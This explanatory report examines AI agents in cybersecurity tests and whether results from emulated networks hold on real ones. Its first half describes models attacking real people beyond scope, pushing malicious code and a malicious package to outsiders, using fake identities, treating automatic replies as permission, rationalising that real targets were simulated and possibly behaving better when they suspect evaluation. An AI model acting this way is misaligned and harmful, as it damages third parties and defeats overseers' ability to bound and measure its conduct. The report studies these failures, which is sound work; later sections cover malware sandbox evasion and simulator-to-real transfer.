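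AISI accepts that its set-up contributed to the attacks on outsiders. The task was hard, nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But some agents attacked outsiders even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

It was also unclear what the agent took to be real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real". Yet the agent apparently then treated the developers on GitHub, which hosted the project, as part of the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, better information about the developers should have prevented it.

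### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI tested this by recreating the situation just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. AISI's control program summarises an agent's earlier work, so the team could restart the attack from an edited summary. They first corrected wording that made real people sound invented, such as "personas". They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. One was that the maintainer was not among the authorised targets.

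In one version of the replay, the agent continued its task for up to 50 turns. It had no internet access, and a language model made up the results of its commands using details from the original transcript. In the other, the team asked the agent questions, such as whether an attack would harm a real person. The team compared the two to see whether an agent that knew the right answer also acted on it.

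The team ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of added information, from none to all 16 pieces. They counted an attack as continuing if the agent carried out, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer. Across ten models, this happened in 42% of runs.

Mythos 5 needed about four additions before it said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Its behaviour did not change, and even with all 16 additions it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The 95% lower bound on its true rate of continuing is therefore about 86%.

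The team then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which told the agent to leave the maintainer alone and undo any earlier action. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%). The explicit order had a far larger effect than information about who the target was. The order appeared in a summary of past work that also described an attack in progress. It might have worked better in the agent's instructions, where such orders usually appear.

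Mythos 5 was the most persistent model, but six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they responded that an attack would harm a real person. Besides Mythos 5, these were Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack.

The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depends on the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap, while the other models showed at most a slight one. Asking about harm may also prompt a model to consider harm it would otherwise have ignored. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs with attacks contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

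### Bad reasons for calling the target fake

When the team asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often answered no and gave reasons that did not support its answer. For example, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the testers, but many human programmers keep such a file. It also wrote that responsible test designers would never make an agent attack a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the test. That follows only if the attack itself was part of the test.

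Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid reasons, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model, including less capable ones from Anthropic. They consider this evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that let it continue its task.

Another result supports that explanation. In replays with all 16 additions, the team questioned Mythos 5 after every turn, and it became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the attack went on. The results of its commands did not justify this change. The team had Claude Opus 5 assess those results, and it judged that they counted against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 of 25 runs and in favour of a link in one.

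The one-sidedness of the 15 reasons is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was a real person and reaching that conclusion seldom required a bad argument. The change over the course of the attack is harder to explain as ordinary error, although the evidence for it relies on one Claude model's assessment of another.

### GPT-6 Astra and a hundred other scenarios

A replay of one incident may reflect the quirks of its transcript. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues had already built a broader test at AISI in September, described in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026). They used an AI model to write 100 scenarios in which an agent faces a hard hacking challenge after earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to be on by accident. As in the replay, a language model made up the results of all the agent's commands.

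GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 was tested on a smaller set of scenarios and never did so. In October, Järviniemi and colleagues reported results for eight models. The last column gives the main kind of reason found in each model's chain of thought when the model did not go through with an attack.

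| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
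| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but Opus 5.5 mainly objected to the attack, while GPT-5.5 mainly expected it to fail or could not get far enough. A propensity test can therefore make a weak model look well behaved, and GPT-5.5 might have attacked more often if the attack had been easier. Opus 4.8's 8% may also be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when the transcript became too long for the model to process.

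GPT-6 Astra acted against outsiders much less often when its instructions stated that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Souly and colleagues added one sentence saying this to the ten scenarios that had most often led the model to attack, and the number of runs in which it acted against outsiders fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49.

On the same ten scenarios without the added sentence, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. The only reply was an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. The model treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was automatic. A human tester who answered "no" might have stopped many of these attacks. Such automatic replies are standard in agent tests, which is another way these tests differ from supervised use.

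### What the models noticed

GPT-6 Astra often recognised that the environment was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 89% of runs it said its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for each other model. Souly and colleagues had tried to prevent this by giving the simulator tools for calculations that language models get wrong and by letting it go back and correct its mistakes. GPT-6 Astra still found real errors, but it also reported errors that were not there, so even a flawless simulator would not have removed all suspicion.

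Souly and colleagues think this awareness may have caused some of GPT-6 Astra's attacks. Its 32% attack rate could therefore overstate how often it would attack real projects. But the attacks exceeded the task's limits even if the targets were imaginary, and the model sometimes wrote that it should treat the effects as real.

An agent's awareness that the test is about its conduct creates the opposite problem. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in such a test in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models mentioned this much more often, and they were also the ones that hardly ever attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether these models have become better behaved or better at recognising such tests.

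To see how large the effect could be, suppose a model never attacks outsiders when it suspects that somebody is checking its conduct, but attacks them in 20% of runs when it doesn't. If it suspects this in 95% of simulated runs, its measured attack rate is 1%, the same as Opus 5's. If it suspects this in only 10% of comparable runs on the real internet, its attack rate there is 18%.

Testers could compare runs with and without signs of suspicion, but they would miss any suspicion the model didn't write down. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the test was for, it named alignment (whether a model acts as its developers and users intend) in 45% of its answers. The true rate of suspicion during the runs could be between 2% and 45%, or outside that range, because the question itself may have suggested the answer.

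### Anthropic's assessments

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines the company's own cases of Claude models entering real systems during tests. The test instructions said that the agent had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. An agent that believed its instructions therefore had some reason to think that any website it reached was an imitation.

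In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation. By September, it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards believing it was in a simulation, and that the company had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. The three incidents Anthropic studied in depth involved different mistakes.

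Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 only the results of individual commands, they were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the model could interpret the evidence properly when it was not in the middle of the task.

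An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and immediately stopped the attack, but in most of Anthropic's reruns it continued. More realistic test environments could make this mistake more common, because a model that has seen convincing imitations has more reason to suspect that a real website is fake.

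Claude Opus 4.7 instead recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. GPT-6 Astra also attacked less often after the testers clarified the scope, as did Mythos 5 after an explicit order in AISI's replay. All three models responded to limits on what they were allowed to do, but information that the target was real had little effect on Mythos 5, at least.

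Anthropic then built its own simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. In AISI's 100 scenarios, those two newer models tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer. Mythos 5 had a much higher rate than the newer Claude models in both tests. The tests counted different actions, but the contrast between them shows how much an attack rate depends on the scenario.

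In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the 30% figure implies for the real internet. The models may have attacked only because the environment was simulated, or they may have been looking for an excuse to attack, as Mythos 5 seems to have done.

Anthropic published its own assessment of the AISI incident on the same day as AISI's replay study. Anthropic called Mythos 5's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The two organisations agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because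 of improved training or because they recognised the test.

Anthropic has some evidence that training helps. In its September study, more training on appropriate behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a test kept separate from that training. This makes a real improvement more plausible but does not rule out AISI's explanation, because the same training could both make a model more careful and teach it to recognise tests of its conduct.

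### A fictional company with a real name

Irregular's test with the invented company name shows that such behaviour can be rare when a task has a proper solution. Agents had to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database. The few that strayed to the real domain with the same name exploited weaknesses, extracted login details and reached a real database.

The details match an incident Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach a fictional target, then used its internet access to find and compromise a real website with the same name.

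Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. AISI's rate of 10 in 122 is more than 800 times as high, but its task was harder, and some of its prompts wrongly implied that there was no permitted solution. Irregular's total probably includes many runs in which the agent could not reach a real target, so its figure does not measure how often agents attack real targets they can reach.

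Irregular argues that the incident shows little about any particular model, because the models mistook a poorly protected website for part of the challenge and most leading models could have broken into it. This argument is reasonable for capability but less convincing for propensity, since Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 knew the company was real and almost never questioned whether it was allowed to attack.

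### How much a replay can prove

AISI's replay is good at showing what changes an agent's behaviour. The simulator was the same whether the summary contained no added information or all 16 pieces, so its flaws affected every condition. Those flaws could still hide an effect if the agent had already decided that everything was fake, because it would then ignore any claim that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 showed little sign of this, as it considered whether its tool results were simulated in only 9% of its replays. The problem was serious enough for GPT-6 Astra that the team left that model out of the main comparison.

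The replay cannot measure how often an agent would start such an attack. It began from a transcript that AISI chose for its severity, at a point where the agent had already acted against the maintainer. Mythos 5's 100% is how often it continued from that point. In the original exercise, it took unsanctioned action of any kind in 21% of runs.

There is also no live comparison, because AISI could not let the agents attack the maintainer again to see whether they behaved the same way. For a closer check, testers could run the same agents against a project on a public website, whose maintainers had agreed to take part, and against an offline copy of it. A person would approve every action that left the test network. But telling the agents about the maintainers' consent would change the choice they faced, and testers who left it out of the instructions would need to be sure that the agents could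 not reach anyone else.

Even without that comparison, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking harmful behaviour in a simulation seriously, even when the agent says that nothing is real. Agents said the same while attacking real people, and OpenAI has reported signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because testers learn little about what an agent would do when it suspects nothing if it behaves well after writing that somebody is probably checking its conduct.

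Mythos 5's persistence is mildly reassuring about capability measurements. If information that the target is real barely changes its behaviour, it probably tries about as hard on an emulated network as on a real one. This may not hold for Opus 5.5, which never continued the attack in AISI's replay. A live test of Opus 5.5 could measure its reluctance more than its skill, unless its instructions made clear that the target's owner had agreed to the test.

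## How earlier results from emulated networks held up on real ones

An agent that tries equally hard in both settings may still do worse on a real network, because it relied on something found only in the test environment. Security researchers faced this problem long before language models could hack. They tested attack detectors on artificial network traffic, studied malware on isolated machines and trained attack agents in simplified simulations. Researchers later compared some of those results with results from real computers, or at least from other environments.

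### Why the internet is hard to simulate

Floyd and Paxson (2001) argue in *Difficulties in Simulating the Internet* that the internet is hard to simulate because it is diverse, large and changes rapidly. Computers follow common rules for sending data, but their software applies those rules in different ways. By 2001, researchers could tell apart more than 400 versions of the software that implements TCP, one basic set of these rules.

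Even rare behaviour can affect many machines on a network as large as the internet. The internet had about 100 million computers at the end of 2000, so an oddity found on one machine in 100,000 would have affected about 1,000 machines. A simulation with 50 machines would probably include no machine with the oddity.

Even large samples of network traffic go out of date. At one laboratory in California, the median size of a file transfer fell from 4,500 bytes to 2,100 in five months, although each median came from at least 60,000 transfers.

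Replaying recorded real traffic does not solve the problem. Computers send data in small chunks called packets, and send them more slowly when the network is congested, so the timing of recorded packets reflects the congestion when they were recorded. If a researcher replays them on a faster network, they still arrive slowly, and the results look plausible but are wrong. Floyd and Paxson recommend recording how much data each program had to send and letting the simulated network determine the timing. A web snapshot has a similar weakness because it holds responses to requests that somebody else made.

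Floyd and Paxson consider simulations useful for understanding how a mechanism works but distrust precise results, such as one method performing 23% better than another. They advise researchers to try a range of scenarios and look for properties that hold across many real networks. They write about network performance, but the exact timing of packets rarely matters to an offensive agent. Their point about the Internet's size matters more, because an attacker may need only one unusual machine.

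### Detecting attacks in artificial traffic

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested intrusion detection systems (programs that watch for signs of an attack) for DARPA. Real traffic would have exposed private emails and passwords, so the laboratory imitated an Air Force base's network and generated its own traffic. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes scripts that acted as hundreds of programmers, secretaries and managers, browsing the web, sending mail and logging in to other machines. The designers matched the traffic to a real base's in several respects, including the number of connections per day and how often people mistyped their passwords. In 1999, they launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types amid this traffic.

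Much of this was emulation. Ordinary operating systems handled the low-level exchange of data, but the users were artificial and a few machines represented thousands.

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh (2000) concentrated on the 1998 test. McHugh objected that the laboratory had published no evidence that detectors would raise similar numbers of false alarms on artificial and real traffic. Real traffic contains harmless oddities, such as malformed packets, that can look like attacks, and McHugh found no sign that the designers had included such oddities in the artificial traffic.

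The traffic volume also seemed low. McHugh estimated it at a few tens of kilobits per second, compared with about 500 for a university building with about 100 workstations. Only about a fifth of the attacks were probes, in which an attacker looks for weaknesses, although real organisations reported probes far more often than any other kind of attack.

Lippmann and colleagues say the low volume was typical of Air Force data from 1998. They also warn that the false alarm rates may not match those at any real site, and recommend additional measurements on real traffic.

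*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) showed how much this could matter with a detector that "could not possibly work". The detector checked only the third of the four numbers (each from 0 to 255) in the sender's address in the first packet of a connection, and raised an alarm if that number had never appeared in the training traffic. It detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%), with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the official evaluation had detected 40–55% of the attacks they were designed to find, with up to 100 false alarms.

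The detector worked because only 29 outside addresses had contacted the imitation base in the attack-free traffic, so a new address usually meant an attack. On a real university server, Mahoney and Chan counted 24,924 addresses, more than half of which appeared only in the second half of the recordings. New visitors constantly reach a public website, so an unfamiliar address there is little sign of an attack. When Mahoney and Chan mixed the server's traffic into the test, their detector found no attacks.

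Another clue came from a counter in each packet that drops by one whenever the packet passes through a router. In many attacks, the counter was one lower than in the background traffic. Mahoney and Chan think this was because the attacks and the background traffic came from different physical machines. The problem came from how the designers had arranged the machines, and it occurred even though real networking software had set the counters.

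Mahoney and Chan then tested four more serious detectors, which they had developed earlier. The table shows how many attacks each one found while raising 100 false alarms. They called a detection "legitimate" if the detector had reacted to something that could plausibly reveal the attack on a real network.

| Detector | Artificial traffic: all detections | Artificial traffic: legitimate | Real traffic added: all detections | Real traffic added: legitimate |
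|---|---|---|---|---|
| NETAD | 128 | 61 | 41 | 27 |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
| PHAD | 51 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 | 12 | 10 |

All four lost more than half of their detections. Across the four, Mahoney and Chan considered about 63% of the lost detections illegitimate. Legitimate detections also fell by about half, partly because real traffic is more varied and causes more false alarms, which can crowd them out.

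The four detectors nevertheless kept the same order. This fits the rule that an environment needs less realism to rank systems than to measure their success rates, although the same two researchers built all four. The order would have changed if it had included the detector they deliberately made useless, which found more attacks than PHAD or ALAD in the artificial traffic but came last once they added real traffic. An environment can therefore rank ordinary systems correctly and still rank one that exploits the environment's flaws far too high.

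The real traffic came from a single university server, and Mahoney and Chan collected it two or three years after the DARPA test. It also contained some real attacks, which may have hidden some of the artificial ones. The exact size of the drop might therefore differ elsewhere.

These experiments tested defenders, but they support the concern that repetitive background traffic in a cyber range can make an offensive agent look weaker than it is.

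### Malware that behaves differently elsewhere

Malware analysts often run a suspicious program in a sandbox that records what it does, such as which files it creates. The program may behave differently on a victim's computer because the version of Windows is different, its operators have sent new instructions, or a person is using the machine. Ramnit, for example, tries to gain extra privileges only if it doesn't already have them and is running on a vulnerable version of Windows 7.

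Some malware also checks for signs of a sandbox and stops if it finds any. WannaCry, which encrypted files on computers around the world in 2017, tried to contact an unregistered web address and stopped if it got a reply. Many analysts think this was a check for sandboxes, since a sandbox that fakes a reply to every network request would have answered. WannaCry would have seemed harmless in such a sandbox. After a researcher registered the address, copies on the real internet that could reach it stopped too.

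*When Malware Changed Its Mind* (Avllazagaj, Zhu et al., 2021) measured how much program behaviour varies outside the laboratory, using records from an antivirus company's software on 5.4 million real Windows computers. The records covered 7.6 million runs of about 26,500 programs, including 2,424 malware samples. Each program had run on at least ten computers.

The team counted the actions in each run, such as creating a file or changing a Windows setting. For each program, they measured the spread between the 25th and 75th percentiles of these counts. They compared only runs within a week of each other, so that changes over time would not affect the result. The median spread was 59 actions for malware and 8 for harmless programs. For file creation alone, it was about 34 and under 2, respectively.

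The details varied even more. For a typical program, no complete file name appeared in every run. But file names from three computers covered about 90% of a program's runs on average, and using more than four computers added little. Testing in a few environments may therefore reveal much more than testing in one, provided they are not copies of the same laboratory machine.

Avllazagaj and colleagues compared real computers only with each other. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) used part of the same data to compare real computers with sandboxes in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*. They tested machine-learning detectors that classify a program by its recorded behaviour. The table shows the share of malware the detectors caught with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless programs.

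| Training records | Test records | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | Sandboxes | About 95% |
| Sandboxes | Real computers | About 17% |
| Real computers | Real computers | About 49% |

The drop from 95% to 17% is only partly due to the sandbox. On real computers, simpler checks had already removed the obvious malware, so the detectors were tested only on the harder cases. Kaya and colleagues estimate that this alone would lower the rate from 95% to about 60%. Comparisons of emulated and live results for an offensive agent have the same problem, because the live targets may be harder.

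The rest of the drop came largely from malware behaving differently in sandboxes than on real computers. Malware that recognises a sandbox often quits early and leaves a very short record, so the detectors learned to treat short records as a sign of malware. That rule worked well on other sandbox records but not on records from real computers, where the malware kept running. Training on records from real computers helped a great deal, but the detectors still missed about half of the malware because the same program left such varied records.

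Malware is an imperfect comparison for AI agents because it may be written to mislead analysts, and most of it follows fixed instructions. An agent that finds an unexpected version of Windows can look for another approach. Its actions might therefore vary more than malware's from one computer to the next, while its success rate varies less.

### Attack agents trained in simulators

Before language models became good at hacking, researchers mainly used reinforcement learning to train automated attackers. Such an attacker is usually a small neural network that receives a list of numbers describing the machines it has found, picks an action from a fixed set, and learns which choices earn rewards.

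Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2023) report in *NASimEmu* that a typical training run of about 41 million steps took 20 hours in their simulator. If each step took a minute on real machines, the same run would take about 78 years on one copy of the network.

Simulators are fast because they leave out nearly all the detail of a real network. According to *The MAL Simulator* (2026), CyberBattleSim, which Microsoft released in 2021, represents a network as a graph of machines with properties such as their services and weaknesses. The attacker can connect to a machine, exploit a weakness on one it already controls, or exploit a weakness remotely. The simulated machines don't run any programs, so none can be misconfigured or crash.

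NASim, another simulator, has similar simplifications. In the version that Janisch and colleagues adapted, an attack is assumed to work whenever the service it targets is present, but on a real network the owner might have fixed the flaw or changed the settings. Firewalls block either all traffic between two parts of the network or none of it. The agent cannot store and reuse stolen passwords, and no defender tries to stop it.

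Janisch and colleagues paired this simulator with an emulator that runs virtual machines. A translation program turns each action from the menu into commands for a standard attack toolkit, then turns the output back into numbers for the agent. They trained an agent in the simulator, then let it attack an emulated network of ten machines, including the router and the attacker's own machine. Within 17 steps, the agent broke into several machines and found the hidden data.

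Connections and attacks sometimes failed for no clear reason, which never happened in the simulator. The agent recovered by trying again, though it had not learned to do so. A failed action left its list of numbers unchanged, so it usually made the same choice again.

This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate. Janisch and colleagues also chose services in the emulator to match those in the simulator. In both, every machine with valuable data ran a particular database program, and the agent's choice of target was consistent with using this as a clue. A real company might run the same program on hundreds of unimportant machines.

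Later work measured transfer, but mostly between simulators. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, trained agents in the CyberWheel simulator and moved them to another, NetSecGame, without further training. The two simulators describe machines and actions differently, so the agents needed some form of translation.

| Translation | Wins in CyberWheel | Wins in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
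| Almost none | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Hand-written rules | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Rules and a trained encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% |

The encoder is a small neural network that makes descriptions from the two simulators look alike. It reduced the gap between the agent's scores in the two simulators from about 52 points to 15, but only because the score in CyberWheel fell. The agent did no better in NetSecGame. Saika and colleagues present the smaller gap as evidence that the agent had learned something more general, but similar scores don't show that an agent will do well in the new setting.

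Choosing actions at random won only 0.2% of games in NetSecGame, so the agents transferred useful skills. Part of the 52-point drop may also be due to difficulty, since Saika and colleagues describe NetSecGame's task as harder.

The encoder mattered much more in CyberBattleSim, where the agent won all 20 games with it and none with hand-written rules alone. With only the rules, the same position in the agent's list of numbers meant different things in the two simulators, and the agent failed because it kept choosing to do nothing.

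Saika and colleagues leave full results on emulated machines to future work, but they report that the transferred agents made choices there similar to those of agents trained for that environment. The difference was 0.085 on a scale where 0 means identical. However, two agents that usually make similar choices can still differ at the one step that determines whether an attack succeeds.

Research in this field often uses "real" to mean an emulated network. *Mind the Gap* (2024), for instance, uses virtual machines as substitutes for real-world environments, and its test machines have the same vulnerability as the original training environment but different settings. Such experiments can show whether skills carry over from simulation to emulation, but not whether they would then carry over to a company's network, where the settings, users and defenders also change.

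### How language-model agents differ

The detectors and the simulator-trained agents both learned whatever predicted success in their training environment, whether or not it was true elsewhere. Detectors treated a new address as a sign of an attack because the imitation base had so few visitors, and a short record as a sign of malware because malware often quit early in sandboxes. The agents depended on even more basic conventions, such as a number's position in a list.

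Language-model agents are much less exposed to that last problem. They read the same text and type the same commands as a human user, so a database's error message means the same thing to them on a range as on a company's network. They also learned much of what they know about databases from manuals, source code and discussions of real systems. They may still fail on an unfamiliar network, but they should be able to understand what they read there.

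Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, tested two language-model agents on a network of 46 machines built for a cyber defence exercise in Singapore. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The agents could explore the network and identify possible weaknesses. One broke into a machine in all three of its runs, but neither agent got from there to other machines.

Tung and colleagues attribute the failures to poor tactical decisions. One agent rejected possible attacks because of a program's version number instead of trying them. The other lost its connection eight times across its three runs, and each time it repeated the break-in instead of first setting up a more stable connection. A weak human attacker might make the same mistakes on a real network, so these failures are better evidence about skill than a simulator-trained agent's failure to understand its inputs is.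 Infrastructure problems also cut the runs short. Newer models have since completed harder ranges.

Language models can still learn habits that work only in tests. AI companies now train them by reinforcement learning too, often in artificial environments. A model that has practised on thousands of small networks might learn that there is always a way in, that valuable data is usually on a database server, or that scanning every machine has no drawbacks. Those habits would help on a similar cyber range but could waste time or raise an alarm on a company's network. Training on a wide range of text gives the model other knowledge to draw on, but does not guarantee that the model will use it.

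Developers can cause the same problem without training the model. If they adjust an agent's prompts and tools until it does well on one range, those changes may be tailored to that range. The agent's score would then rise more than its ability to attack other networks.

Testers could look for such shortcuts by copying Mahoney and Chan's method of testing something that should fail. For example, they could write a simple script that always attacks the machine with the oldest software. If the script gets far into a range, the range probably contains such shortcuts. Testers could also change details that should not affect a skilled attacker, such as machine names or where the valuable data is, and check whether the agent's score falls.

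A stable score would suggest only that the score does not depend on the details the testers changed. Mahoney and Chan could see how unusual 29 addresses were because they could compare them with traffic from a real server. The designers of a cyber range also need data from real networks to know which of its regularities are artificial.

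## Results against live systems compared with test results

AI agents have already attacked real networks, sometimes with the owners' permission. The results offer a first check on whether test scores predict performance against live systems. Authorised studies give the strongest evidence because researchers choose the agents and record each run. Reports of criminal attacks are weaker evidence because they usually describe the successes but omit how many attempts failed, how much people helped the agent and how the attackers chose their targets.

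### Agents and professionals on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten security professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university's computer science network. The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets, five of which outsiders could not reach directly. Each professional received $2,000, a student-level account and up to ten hours to work. The agents attacked from the same kind of machine as the professionals.

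The team tested six existing set-ups and its own control program, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model gives tasks to other models, which can work in parallel, and a separate module checks their findings. One version of ARTEMIS used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used Claude Sonnet 4 for the tasks and a mix of five models as supervisor. Both ran for 16 hours, but the team counted only results from the first ten.

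| Participant | Reports | Valid reports | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Average professional | 7.1 | 6.9 | 61.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The other three set-ups found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo got stuck while scouting the network. ARTEMIS used the same models as Claude Code and MAPTA without any refusals, so those two failures reflect poor elicitation rather than the models' lack of skill.

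The total score adds up points for each weakness *i*:

total score = Σ<sub>i</sub> (D<sub>i</sub> + E<sub>i</sub> + W<sub>i</sub>)

D is the difficulty of finding the weakness, E is the difficulty of exploiting it, and W is its severity, from 1 to 8 points. If a participant confirmed a weakness but did not exploit it, the formula subtracts a fifth of E instead of adding E. These weights are a matter of judgement, but they hardly affect the main result. The better version of ARTEMIS comes second or third when ranked by total score, valid reports, severity or difficulty.

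The formula has no penalty for false alarms, which were the agents' clearest weakness. Of the professionals' 71 reports, 2 were invalid, compared with 7 of ARTEMIS's 22. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that a default password worked because the server's reply looked like a success, but the reply only led back to the login page, which a person looking at a screen would have seen at once.

ARTEMIS worked entirely through text commands, which hurt it on one machine and helped it on another. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take over a Windows machine through a graphical remote-control page, while ARTEMIS reported minor faults in the same page and moved on. The professionals gave up on an old server because its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not load it. Both versions of ARTEMIS connected to it from the command line and broke in. ARTEMIS had this way in because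 the real network was old, and a newly built cyber range would probably not contain such a server.

When the team gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses it had missed, the agent found each in at least one run. Like GPT-5.5 in AgentCyberRange, it had more trouble finding weaknesses than exploiting them. This result from an emulated network does seem to hold on a real one, at least for two related models.

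ARTEMIS also cost less per valid report than the professionals did. The GPT-5 version cost about $18 an hour and the mixed version $59, while Lin and colleagues put a professional's rate at $60. Over the ten counted hours, the two versions cost roughly $30 and $66 per valid report, compared with $290 for the professionals at the study's flat fee. The agents' figures exclude the researcher who watched them throughout and the time staff need to dismiss false alarms.

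The study shows how agents cope with a large, cluttered and ageing network, but not with its defenders, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Each set-up ran only once, so the gap between nine valid reports and six could be due to chance.

No one knows how many weaknesses the network had in total. The professionals found 49 distinct ones, most of which only one or two people noticed, so many more probably remained. The results also come from a single network, whose owner was willing to let strangers attack it. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably find more.

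### What Cybench predicted

Three of these agents also have scores on Cybench, the set of CTF tasks from past competitions. Lin and colleagues ran GPT-5 themselves and took Claude Sonnet 4's score from the public leaderboard.

| Agent | Cybench | Live network | Time before the agent stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 | Worked for the full ten hours |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 | Under two hours |
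| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 | Under two hours |

The first two percentages fit 18 and 17 solved tasks out of 37. GPT-5 therefore solved one more Cybench task with ARTEMIS than with CyAgent, but its score on the live network nearly tripled. A Cybench task ends when the agent finds the flag, so an agent gains little from keeping good notes, following several leads at once or continuing after its first success. These habits matter a great deal on a network of 8,000 machines.

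Lin and colleagues had not expected ARTEMIS to help much with puzzles on a single machine. But a developer who tested it only on Cybench could have concluded that it would barely help an attacker. A large cyber range would have been more likely to reveal ARTEMIS's benefit, since sustained work also helps there.

GPT-5 also scored well above Claude Sonnet 4 on Cybench, but below it on the live network when both used CyAgent. This reversal is weak evidence because each model had a single run, in which it found four valid weaknesses.

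### Bug bounties and the Cathedral case

In a bug bounty, a company invites outsiders to attack some of its systems and pays for valid reports. The company checks each report, so an agent gets no credit for false claims of success. An agent's bounty record is therefore a useful comparison for its benchmark score, if both come from the same version. Outsiders may find it hard to get both results for the same version of a commercial product. Lin and colleagues describe tools like XBOW, an autonomous security tester, as closed-source and inaccessible to many.

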